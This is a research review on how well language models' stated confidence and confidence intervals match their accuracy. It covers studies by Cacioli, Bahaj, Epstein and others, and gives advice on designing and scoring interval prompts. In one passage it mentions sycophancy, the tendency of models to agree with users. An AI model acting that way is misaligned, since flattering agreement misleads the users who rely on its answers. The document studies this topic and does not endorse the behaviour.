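In April 2026, Cacioli tested seven small models on 524 trivia questions and found that their stated confidence barely varied. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They got between 59% and 76% of the questions right, but stated 95% confidence or more for between 72% and 97% of their answers, depending on the model. Two of the models never stated confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers.

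Cacioli argues that rescaling the numbers, as with the hypothetical model B in the previous section, can't work here. Suppose a model gives 95% on 970 of 1,000 questions and gets 590 of those right. Rescaling can turn every 95% into 61%, which matches the share of right answers. But the 380 wrong answers still have the same confidence as the 590 right ones, because any formula that takes only the reported number as its input gives the same output for the same number. Rescaling worked for model B because its two confidence values had very different hit rates.

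The argument applies only to answers with the same stated confidence. If a model states 95% for some answers and 100% for others, and is right more often at 100%, rescaling can still use that difference. Cacioli's data showed little difference of this kind.

The problem may come from how the models were asked as much as from the models themselves. Cacioli used one short prompt and always took each model's most likely reply. Averaged across the seven models, confidence did track question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50.

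Retraining can add information to stated confidence that rescaling can't. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up study, sampled ten answers from Google's Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to report a confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The first attempt kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about chance.

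Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence values stayed at 0.501, so the gain did not come from practising the format alone. The retrained model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it reported 5% and 77% of the time when it reported 95%. Rescaling would now be useful, because the two values correspond to different accuracy rates. However, retraining also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%.

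### More confidence in answers presented as the model's own

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, some marked as the user's and some as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether this marking affects the model's confidence in an answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options in turn either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct.

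Six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families reported percentage confidence that averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. With percentages, the difference was only 1.5 points in the larger Llama 3.1 but 35 points in the larger Qwen3. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference with percentages was 11 points.

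Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. When the same options came from the user, the totals were between 135% and 243%. Presenting the options as the model's own therefore makes the inconsistency worse, but it isn't the only cause.

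The researchers inserted all four of these "own" answers, including the three wrong ones, so the models hadn't chosen any of them. The wording also changed from "the answer" to "your answer". The experiment therefore shows an effect of attribution and phrasing, not that a model recognises its own work. *Sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the users' answers.

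Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend passing a model's answer back to it as if the user had written it. This reduced calibration error, including on questions without answer options. But a model that is overconfident about everything becomes better calibrated whenever its confidence falls, even if it falls equally for right and wrong answers. Showing that the method helps users find wrong answers would require a measure of discrimination such as AUROC, and the study relies on ECE and the Brier score.

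A tester can avoid the impossible totals by asking about all the options at once. Michael and colleagues did this with their multiple-choice questions, telling models that the probabilities should sum to 1. In another test, they gave models prewritten answers with a prompt that described each answer as the model's own. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 95.7% confidence on average, although only 52.1% of the answers were right. OpenAI's o3 reported 53.8%, so this framing affects some models much more than others.

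### What reasoning before answering changes

Developers train *reasoning models* to work through a problem at length before answering. LifeEval provides the best evidence that this improves reported confidence. For the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested, confidence correlated with the true probability of success at 0.94 on average, compared with 0.48 for the six chat models. The chat models also wrote a short explanation before answering, so the study compares long, trained reasoning with brief explanations.

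Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. The life tables are public, and an automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from them in about 71% of their answers. The check found such signs in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers. On the 692 answers without them, its hard-easy slope was 0.177, far below GPT-4o's 0.598 on answers that also showed no sign of the tables. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, though the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

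*Confidence Bench* allows a tighter comparison because it includes GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. ECE hardly changed, at 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 respectively. These scores support a modest gain from low to standard effort and none beyond it, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that more reasoning goes with better calibration.

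Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task, including tasks with many steps. Every model was overconfident, and several frontier models became more overconfident as they worked through the steps. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. Most models still distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models.

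Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the wording of models' reasoning. They had another model rate how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got 87% right on olympiad mathematics, with an average decisiveness of 0.75. On a set of expert questions, it got 11% right, with an average decisiveness of 0.55. Its wording was more tentative on the expert questions, but decisiveness fell much less than accuracy did.

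Gani and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's wording matched its internal confidence, rather than whether its answers were right. They compared ordinary models with versions of the same models trained to reason, and found that the training did not by itself improve the match. Their three estimates of internal confidence disagreed with one another, so the size of any mismatch is uncertain.

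These results conflict less than they seem to. A model estimating a lifespan can reason about the probability itself, since the question gives the person's age and the margin of error. On a mathematics problem or a long task, the model reasons to find an answer, and it can make a mistake without becoming less sure. This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly by keeping the model fixed and changing only what it reasoned about.

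Rewarding a reasoning model for good calibration does not necessarily fix the problem, and Wang and colleagues offer a reason. They sampled ten replies per question from three small reasoning models, and fewer than 5% of the replies had confidence below 50%. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A confidence value that the model rarely tries gets little chance to earn a reward. For a simplified model that picks from a fixed list of confidence values, the push on each value is

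*π* × (*u* − *J*)

where *π* is the probability of choosing that value, *u* is its expected reward and *J* is the model's average reward. If the model reports 30% only once in a hundred replies, the push towards 30% is a hundredth of the gap in reward, however well 30% would have fitted the question.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 replies to each question and set each reply's target confidence halfway between the share of replies that were right and that reply's own score, which was 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 60% were right, a right reply got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. They trained on equal numbers of replies for each target, so that low values were as common as high ones. Across 16 sets of questions, this improved both calibration and discrimination for all five training methods they tried. This agrees with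 Cacioli's result on Gemma that a model needs examples of low confidence in training before it can use low confidence well.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the newest models

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is one of the few major benchmarks to report calibration alongside accuracy. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

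In late November 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39 points. The second most accurate got 46.5% right, with an error of 20 points, the lowest on the board. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, a new entry, got 46.1% right and had no calibration error listed.

A model's accuracy limits how large its calibration error can be, because a model that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error about equal to its error rate, as with ECE. The table compares calibration error with error rate in Scale's results of 1 May 2026, as listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

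| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always reported 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error was only slightly lower than it would have been if the model had always claimed certainty. Amazon's Nova Pro, a much weaker model, had a larger error, but it was further below what always claiming certainty would have produced. When the benchmark appeared in January 2025, models typically had errors above 80 points and got fewer than 10% of the questions right. In April, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) reported markedly lower errors for those two models than for their predecessors. Errors have fallen since then partly because models get more answers right, which narrows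 the gap between confidence and accuracy even if their stated confidence stays the same.

The benchmark probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions. Its makers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed, which favours questions that lead models to a plausible wrong answer. Errors in the answer key add to this. According to a February 2026 version of the same article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the true answer counts as overconfident. Scale Labs announced a cleaned-up version of the benchmark in September 2026.

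### Ranking answers and stating a probability

A capable model's reported confidence is usually at least somewhat useful for ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. On *Confidence Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was right steadily more often as its confidence rose, and users could have found many of its errors by checking its least confident answers first. The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Cacioli's small models show that a model's confidence can't be assumed to be useful in this way without testing.

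The percentages themselves are much less dependable, even for one model. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories of *Confidence Bench*, yet its calibration error was 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 34% of the answers right. Michael and colleagues found similar differences between tests even when a single research team used similar prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval, 14 points overconfident on true-or-false trivia and 6 points underconfident on reading comprehension. A user who subtracted 14 points from every percentage to correct for the trivia result would put its confidence on the reading questions 20 points too low.

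## How to ask for intervals at a chosen confidence level

When a test sets the confidence level, other factors can also move the model's bounds or keep them still, and their effects can be mistaken for a response to the level or a failure to respond. Four published tests used quite different questions and answer formats. Bahaj and colleagues took numerical questions from medical and general-knowledge exams and from company accounts. Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from *Fermi questions*, which ask for a rough estimate of something hard to look up. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked for forecasts of figures that would later appear in the news. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, asked for averages within narrow groups, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes, and had models describe a whole probability distribution instead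 of a range.

| | Questions | Levels requested | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | Exam facts, company accounts | 60, 70, 80, 90, 95% | Lower and upper bound |
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi estimates | 90, 95, 99, 99.8% | Two whole powers of ten |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future quantities | 80, 90, 95% | Lower bound, median, upper bound |
| Renda and colleagues | Averages computed from datasets | None | A type of distribution and its parameters |

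### Choosing the questions

If a model knows that a course of vaccine takes three doses, "3 to 3" is the right interval at both 60% and 95% confidence. A test with many such questions can therefore hide the fact that a model correctly widens its other intervals when asked for more confidence. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers exactly and is perfectly calibrated on the other 40. Its hit rate is 84% when the tester requests 60% confidence (60 known answers plus 24 of the other 40) and 98% when the tester requests 95%. The hit rate rises by 14 points, not the 35 the tester expected, and the median width is zero at both levels.

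Exam questions are especially prone to this problem because models have often learned the answers. But the problem can't explain all of Bahaj and colleagues' results. On the company accounts, GPT-4o-mini's intervals missed the correct value about four times in five, so the model did not know most of those answers.

Fermi questions leave more room for doubt, but some of that doubt is about the reference answer. One FermiEval question is how much force acts on a tennis ball served at 120 miles an hour. The reference answer is about 1,000 newtons, but the force depends on how long the ball touches the racket, which isn't given. A wide interval might reflect uncertainty about physics or about the contact time the question's writer assumed.

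Renda and colleagues avoid both problems by computing new facts from existing data. They take a large dataset, choose up to three conditions at random, and compute an average for the rows that meet them, such as the mean weight of adults over 40 who have diabetes and take medication for depression. They keep a condition only if it shifts the average by at least 5%. Few of these averages are likely to have been published, but a model can make a sensible estimate if it has learned, for example, how weight varies with age and illness. This method produced 178 questions on health, pay and company funding. Nineteen of them have no conditions, and a model may have memorized some of those answers, such as the average weight of American adults. The true values also have some sampling error because they come from a limited number of people or companies.

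When a question asks for an average, the interval should express uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual values. The weights of individual adults, for example, cover a much wider range than the plausible values for their average weight, so a model that confuses the two will give a much wider interval than it should. Renda and colleagues warn against this confusion in every version of their prompt.

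Questions about future quantities are attractive because a model can't have memorised the answers. Qin and Andriushchenko wrote 1,000 questions about outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026 and tested only models whose training data ended before then. They also tried to remove questions that a model could answer from memory, but the filter was imperfect. Of the three examples they publish, one is about the death toll of an air crash in June 2025 and another is about the size of a climate finance pledge that governments agreed in November 2024. Only the third, about the silver supply deficit for 2025, concerns an outcome that was still undecided. Forecasting questions also become less useful over time, because later models may have been trained on the answers.

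Derived averages are probably the best default for testing whether a model's intervals widen when more confidence is requested. A few facts that every model knows, such as the number of days in a leap year, make a useful control. If the intervals widen on those too, it suggests that the model is applying a fixed rule to every number.

### Choosing the levels

The range of requested levels limits how large a change a tester can expect to see. The table shows the change that each published set of levels should produce in a perfectly calibrated model, and compares it with the change for a set running from 50% to 95%. The figures for width assume that the model's belief follows a bell curve.

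| Lowest and highest level | Rise in hit rate | Widest interval compared with narrowest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 95% (Bahaj and colleagues) | 35 points | 2.3 times |
| 80% and 95% (Qin and Andriushchenko) | 15 points | 1.5 times |
| 90% and 99.8% (Epstein and colleagues) | 9.8 points | 1.9 times |
| 50% and 95% | 45 points | 2.9 times |

FermiEval's levels should still nearly double the width, so they are reasonable for studying widths. They are poor for studying hit rates because, with 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between two hit rates near 60% is about 3 points if the two sets of results are independent. An overconfident model whose hit rate rose by about 5 points, half as much as it should, would be hard to tell from one whose hit rate didn't change.

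Levels of 50%, 80% and 95% are a good choice for most tests. Because they are far apart, though, a model that understands only "fairly sure" and "very sure" could pass, so success would not show that it can tell 90% from 95%. People also publish far more 95% intervals than 50% ones, and a model may handle the 50% request badly only because it is unfamiliar. Each extra level requires another full set of replies, and 500 questions at three levels with five repeats already require 7,500.

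Testing very high confidence levels takes many questions. At 99%, a calibrated model should miss only five questions in 500, so a few errors in the answer key could double its measured miss rate.

### Choosing the answer format

FermiEval asks for two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, which stand for a range from 10^*L* to 10^*U*. This suits quantities that vary enormously in size, but rounding the exponents to whole numbers can hide any widening of the interval when more confidence is asked for.

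If a model's belief about an answer is normal on this scale, centred on 10^6 with a standard deviation of one power of ten, its intervals should extend 1.64 powers to either side at 90%, 1.96 at 95% and 2.58 at 99%. However, the format allows only whole powers. Rounding outward gives half-widths of 2, 2 and 3, so the model gives 10^4 to 10^8 at both 90% and 95%. Rounding to the nearest whole power gives the same three half-widths, but it also rounds the 99.8% half-width from 3.09 to 3, so the interval doesn't widen between 99% and 99.8% either.

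Rounding intervals outward to whole powers of ten hides more of their widening when the model is more certain. If the standard deviation is 0.3 powers of ten, a factor of two, the rounded half-width is one power of ten at all four confidence levels.

The true answers that Epstein and colleagues used were also rounded to whole powers of ten, so the range from 10^4 to 10^8 counts as a hit for any value between roughly 10^3.5 and 10^8.5. The first model above would therefore have a hit rate of 98.8% at both the 90% and 95% levels. Rounding can hide differences between confidence levels, but it can't explain why real models' intervals missed so often, because it makes hits easier. Allowing one decimal place in the exponent would give the four levels distinct values: 1.6, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.1.

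Small counts cause the same trouble. If the plausible answers are 2, 3 and 4, there are few intervals to choose from, so neighbouring confidence levels will often share one. Quantities in the hundreds or more, or measurements with decimals, avoid this.

Asking a model for a whole distribution removes the rounding and lets the tester calculate an interval at any confidence level. But it can't test whether the model gives wider intervals when asked for more confidence. The tester calculates the intervals from the model's mean and standard deviation, so the 95% interval is always wider than the 60% interval. The format is better for testing whether a model can usefully estimate its uncertainty without being asked for a particular confidence level.

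This method also requires the model to apply some statistics. In one of their prompts, Renda and colleagues explain that for a lognormal distribution the model must give the logarithm of the median. If the model writes 30 for a median of 30 dollars, it has stated a median of about ten trillion dollars. They left the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, out of most of their analysis because it misread units and its errors were orders of magnitude larger than the others'. They also tried asking for a mean and standard deviation, or for five percentiles, and found that these choices made little difference to the quality of the estimates from GPT-4o or o4-mini.

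Their percentile prompt includes a worked example that could mislead a model. It describes summer temperatures as normally distributed, with 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees. But a normal distribution with those 25th and 75th percentiles would have a 5th percentile of 21.1 and a 95th of 30.9. A model that copied the example's spacing would make its 90% interval twice as wide as its 50% interval, when it should be 2.4 times as wide for a normal distribution. It's safer to leave numerical examples out.

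### Wording the request

The prompt "Give a 90% confidence interval" leaves the model to work out what the tester means. Bahaj and colleagues instead define each bound by the chance that the answer falls beyond it. This is a good idea if the formula is right. For a *c*% interval, the chance on each side should be (100 − *c*)/2, which is 5% for a 90% interval. The template in their appendix appears to halve only the *c*, giving 100 − *c*/2. For a 90% interval, that is 55% on each side, an impossible total of 110%. The template's next sentence requires the model to be *c*% sure that the answer lies between the bounds.

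If the models received the formula as printed, their instructions were contradictory, and the finding that interval widths didn't follow the confidence level would be weaker evidence about the models. The error may be only in the printed version. A tester can catch such errors by reading the prompt for every level with the numbers filled in.

The same template tells the model to set the bounds further apart the more unsure it is. That is good advice for adjusting to a question's difficulty, but it doesn't mention the requested confidence level. It could even backfire, because a model told to be 95% sure might conclude that it should act less unsure and narrow the range. An instruction about width should mention the level or be left out. The search version of *QuantSightBench* has a similar instruction to use "wide intervals" if the model finds no relevant articles.

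The prompt should always state the confidence level. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out, the hit rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were each about seven percentage points lower than when the prompt asked for 90% intervals.

A tester must also decide whether to ask for one range or two separate bounds. An 80% range with equal risk on both sides is equivalent to one value that the person is 90% sure is too low and another that they are 90% sure is too high, but people answer the two questions differently. In experiments that the psychologists Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman published in 2004, people's 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a single range and 57% when they gave two bounds, according to a blog post co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern. Soll and Klayman suggested that producing each bound separately makes people draw on more evidence, as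 *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) explains.

None of the four tests shows whether language models share this habit. Bahaj and colleagues define the bounds separately but then restate the request as a single range, and the model gives both bounds in one reply. A proper comparison would ask for the lower and upper bounds in separate conversations for half the trials. The higher hit rate in people also doesn't show that asking for two bounds makes widths respond more to the confidence level, because the ranges could be wider at every level.

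Another approach from psychology doesn't ask for a confidence level. In his dissertation, Haran divided the whole range of answers into intervals and had people give a probability for each, adding up to 100%. The ranges he derived from these probabilities contained the truth significantly more often than the 90% ranges people gave directly, or the ranges between their estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles. Testers could measure a language model's uncertainty the same way, but they would have to choose the intervals, and their choice would reveal which answers are plausible.

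### Separate conversations or all levels together

The tester can request each level in a fresh conversation or put all the levels in one prompt. These test different abilities.

If each level is requested in a separate conversation, the model sees only "80%" or only "95%" and has to choose a suitable width with nothing to compare it with. This is closer to ordinary use, since a user normally asks for one interval. It is also the stricter test, and chance variation between replies can make a 95% interval narrower than an 80% one.

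When one prompt asks for both an 80% and a 95% interval, the model can get the order right by adding a little to each side of the 80% interval. This shows that the model can apply the rule that higher confidence calls for a wider range. It doesn't show that the widths are right or that the model would produce them if asked for one level alone.

Asking the same questions both ways, with the confidence levels side by side and in separate conversations, is worthwhile because it helps show whether a model lacks the concept of confidence or fails to follow the instruction. If its intervals widen at higher levels only in the side-by-side version, the model can apply the rule but doesn't apply it to a single request. The tester should vary the order of the levels in the side-by-side version, because a model may just make each new interval wider than the last.

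Everything except the confidence level must stay the same. This is difficult when models can search, because a model might find different articles at 80% and 95% and change its interval for that reason. When Qin and Andriushchenko compared levels, they gave models a fixed background text and no search tool. It is also best to leave out hints. Bahaj and colleagues added a supposedly misleading range from "a book", but they had generated the ranges around the correct answer. Hit rates on the company accounts more than doubled, and they acknowledge that this may undermine the results.

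### Repeats, unreadable replies and reversed bounds

A model can give different intervals in reply to the same prompt, so Bahaj and colleagues gave the models the same prompt several times. Repeats let a tester check whether intervals differ more between two confidence levels than between two replies at the same level. The repeats should use the same sampling settings at every level.

Testers should score each reply separately and average the results within each question, rather than merge the repeats into one range that covers them all. When Bahaj and colleagues merged three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges this way, its hit rate on the company accounts rose from 18% to 34%. But the tester made the merged range, so it doesn't show how the model responds to a 90% request.

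A question needs to specify the place, date, unit and source of the figure, because unclear questions produce unusable intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. It gave a range of 4.52 to 4.96 million for the metropolitan area and a separate estimate for the city proper, which has fewer than half as many people. The metropolitan range was sensible, but it would have missed completely if scored against the city's population.

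Some models ask for clarification instead of giving an interval. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which requested 95% intervals, reports that most of its invalid replies were such requests and considers them appropriate when the model's confidence is low. If models do ask for clarification when their confidence is low, excluding those replies removes the questions on which the intervals would have been widest. The tester should count these refusals at each level and compare widths only on questions that have a valid interval at every level. Otherwise, a model that refuses more of the hard questions at 95% could seem to narrow its intervals as the level rises.

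When a model reverses an interval's bounds, it is usually by mistake, and most often with negative numbers, as in "−5 to −10". FermiEval's prompt tells models to put the smaller number first. If the bounds are still reversed, the tester can swap them and report how often this happened. Otherwise the interval would have a negative width and could never count as a hit.

A tester who plans to use logarithms, as Qin and Andriushchenko do in their scoring, needs to decide in advance how to handle zero and negative bounds, which have no logarithm. Such bounds may be reasonable. A silver market could end the year in surplus, for example, so the lower bound for its deficit could be negative. It's simplest to leave questions that allow zero or negative bounds out of any analysis on a log scale.

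### A prompt to start from

The prompt below asks for an 80% interval in a separate conversation. To ask for a different level, the tester changes only the percentages. For a 50% interval, 80% becomes 50% and both 10% figures become 25%. For a 95% interval, 80% becomes 95% and both 10% figures become 2.5%.

> Estimate the quantity described below. Give a lower bound and an upper bound such that you are 80% sure the true value lies between them. There should be a 10% chance that the true value is below your lower bound and a 10% chance that it is above your upper bound.
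>
> Quantity: the average body weight, in kilograms, of US adults over 40 with diagnosed diabetes, as measured in the 2017–2018 National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. Your range should describe your uncertainty about this average, not the variation between individual people.
>
> You may reason briefly first. If you are unsure, give your best range anyway and do not ask for more information. End with one line in exactly this form, with the smaller number first, using plain digits and one decimal place, without units or commas:
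>
> LOWER = [number]; UPPER = [number]

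## Hit rates at each requested confidence level

When a tester requests intervals at a confidence level *c*, it matters how far their hit rate (*coverage* in statistics) is from *c* and how much it rises when *c* rises.

The distance between the hit rate and the requested level shows whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. A hit rate of 70% at the 90% level is 20 points short, so the intervals are too narrow. The slope is the change in hit rate divided by the change in requested level. It is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model and 0 for a model whose hit rate is the same at every level.

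A model's hit rate can rise in step with the requested confidence without matching it, or match it at one level without rising at all. If a model's hit rates are 40%, 60% and 75% at the 60%, 80% and 95% levels, its slope (the change in hit rate per point of requested confidence) is 1, but it is 20 percentage points short at each level. A model that hits 80% at all three levels has a slope of 0, yet it looks perfectly calibrated if only 80% intervals are requested.

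### The interval score

A model could reach a hit rate of 100% by giving absurdly wide ranges. The *interval score*, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, prevents this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an interval from *L* to *U*, with α = 1 − *c*:

score = (*U* − *L*) + (2/α) × (distance from the true value to the nearer bound, or 0 for a hit)

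Lower scores are better. Suppose the interval is 3 to 5 and the true value is 6. The width is 2 and the miss distance is 1. At the 90% level, α is 0.1, so the penalty is 20 and the score, width plus penalty, is 22. At the 99% level, α is 0.01, so the penalty is 200 and the score is 202.

The multiplier 2/α makes the score proper, meaning that the best strategy is to give exactly the bounds the tester asked for. Raising the lower bound slightly narrows every interval by that amount, but it adds 2/α times that amount to the penalty whenever the true value lies below the bound. These effects balance when the chance of the true value lying below the bound is α/2, or 5% for a 90% interval.

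The score is useful for comparing models or methods at the same confidence level, but scores at different levels are not directly comparable. In the example, the score rose ninefold although the interval and the true value stayed the same. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse at higher levels. With a normal distribution, the expected score is 4.1 standard deviations at 90% and 5.8 at 99%. On FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues measured an average score for GPT-4o-mini of 27.9 at 90%, 55.6 at 95% and 237.6 at 99%. Repeating the 90% intervals at the 99% level would have raised the score almost tenfold through the penalty alone, so the increase doesn't mean that the model's 99% intervals were eight times worse.

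### Two models at five levels

Bahaj and colleagues published the most complete set of hit rates by level. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini on 3,262 questions about company accounts from the FinQA dataset, 2,058 medical questions, and 1,606 general-knowledge questions from MMLU. They used two prompts, one that asked for the interval directly and one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. All figures are percentages, except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

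| Questions | Model | Prompt | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | Change, 60 to 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | Direct | 7.4 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 | −1.3 |
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | Reasoning | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 17.0 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 19.0 | 21.1 | +4.1 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning | 19.8 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 20.3 | 21.5 | +1.8 |
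| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | Direct | 49.4 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 47.7 | 48.3 | −1.1 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | Reasoning | 48.7 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 48.5 | −0.2 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 60.4 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 60.3 | −0.1 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning | 66.9 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 68.5 | +1.6 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | Direct | 60.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 59.4 | −0.6 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | Reasoning | 58.7 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 | −1.0 |
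| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 68.9 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 67.1 | −1.8 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning | 81.2 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 80.1 | 79.6 | −1.7 |

The hit rate should have risen by 35 points in every row. It fell in nine of the twelve rows, and the largest rise was 4.1 points, a slope of 0.12.

The standard deviations that Bahaj and colleagues publish alongside these figures measure how much results varied when they repeated the same questions, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. By the usual formula, the standard error of GPT-4o-mini's hit rate is about 0.7 points on FinQA and 1.2 on MMLU. Its rise of 4.1 points on FinQA is therefore probably real, while its fall of 1.8 on MMLU could be chance, and neither change is close to 35 points.

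A model whose hit rate stays flat as the requested confidence rises can be underconfident at low levels and overconfident at high ones. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini's hit rate on MMLU was 9 points above the target at the 60% level and 28 points below it at the 95% level. With the reasoning prompt, its hit rate at the 80% level was 80.9%, so a tester who had requested only 80% intervals would have reported almost perfect calibration.

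Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the models are generally overprecise. This fits the results on company accounts, where every hit rate was below 22%. On MMLU, it would be more accurate to say that the hit rate varied with other factors but not with the requested confidence level. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its hit rate by about 12 points, but asking for 95% confidence instead of 60% did not raise it. The model may have known some of the answers exactly, which would have made the expected rise smaller but would not have eliminated it.

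Letting the model reconsider its intervals didn't help either. Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals for each question and asked it to pick the best one and propose an improvement. The proposed intervals had lower average hit rates than the picked ones: 14.9% against 18.1% on the company accounts, 51.0% against 60.6% on the medical questions, and 58.9% against 67.5% on MMLU.

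### FermiEval and the perception tunnel

On FermiEval's 500 test questions, GPT-4o-mini's hit rates were 63%, 59% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, each with a standard error of about 2.2 points. The hit rate rose by 1 point between the 90% and 99% levels, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the two results are independent. This rules out the 9-point rise that well-calibrated intervals would show, but not a rise half that size. Across the models Epstein and colleagues tested, 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time on average.

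The researchers got much higher hit rates from GPT-4o-mini without asking it for an interval. They asked for a single whole exponent and looked at the probability the model assigned to each possible reply. They added up these probabilities, starting with the most probable exponent, until the total passed the requested level, then took the range from the smallest to the largest exponent included. These ranges had hit rates of 85%, 89% and 90%. The model's output probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than its written intervals did, although the researchers, not the model, applied the requested level.

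These ranges hit more often than the written intervals, but they were also wider. At the 90% level, they scored worse (33.3 against 27.9, where lower is better) despite hitting 22 points more often. At 95% and 99%, where the score penalizes misses more heavily, they scored better.

Epstein and colleagues propose a *perception tunnel* to explain the low hit rates. They assume that the model has a full probability distribution for the answer but uses only a window of it in each reply. The window holds a fixed share β of the probability and falls in a random place. The model treats the window as the whole distribution, so when asked for a 90% interval it reports the middle 90% of the window, and likewise for other levels.

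The theory gives a testable prediction. An interval that takes the middle share *c* of a window, when the window holds a share β of the full distribution, contains

β × *c*

of the full distribution. If that distribution is itself well calibrated, this is also the hit rate. A proof in the paper's appendix prints *c* divided by β at this step, but multiplication follows from the definitions. With β = 0.65, division would give a probability of 1.52 at the 99% level, which is impossible. The theory's main theorem doesn't use that line.

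| Requested level | GPT-4o-mini's hit rate | 95% range for the hit rate | Prediction with β = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% to 67% | 58.5% |
| 95% | 59% | 55% to 63% | 61.8% |
| 99% | 64% | 60% to 68% | 64.4% |

The prediction is just outside the range at 90% and inside it at the other two levels. But a constant hit rate of 62% is inside all three ranges, so these results can't distinguish the theory from a model that ignores the requested confidence level.

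Bahaj and colleagues' data are a harder test because they cover a wider range of levels, and the theory predicts that the hit rate rises in proportion to the level. On the company accounts, GPT-4o-mini's hit rate of 17.0% at the 60% level implies a β of 0.28 and so a hit rate of 27.0% at the 95% level, but the actual rate was 21.1%. On MMLU, a hit rate of 68.9% at the 60% level would require a β of 1.15, which is impossible because β is a share and can't be larger than 1. MMLU may not be a fair test of the theory, though, because the theory assumes a continuous range of possible answers and many exam answers are small whole numbers.

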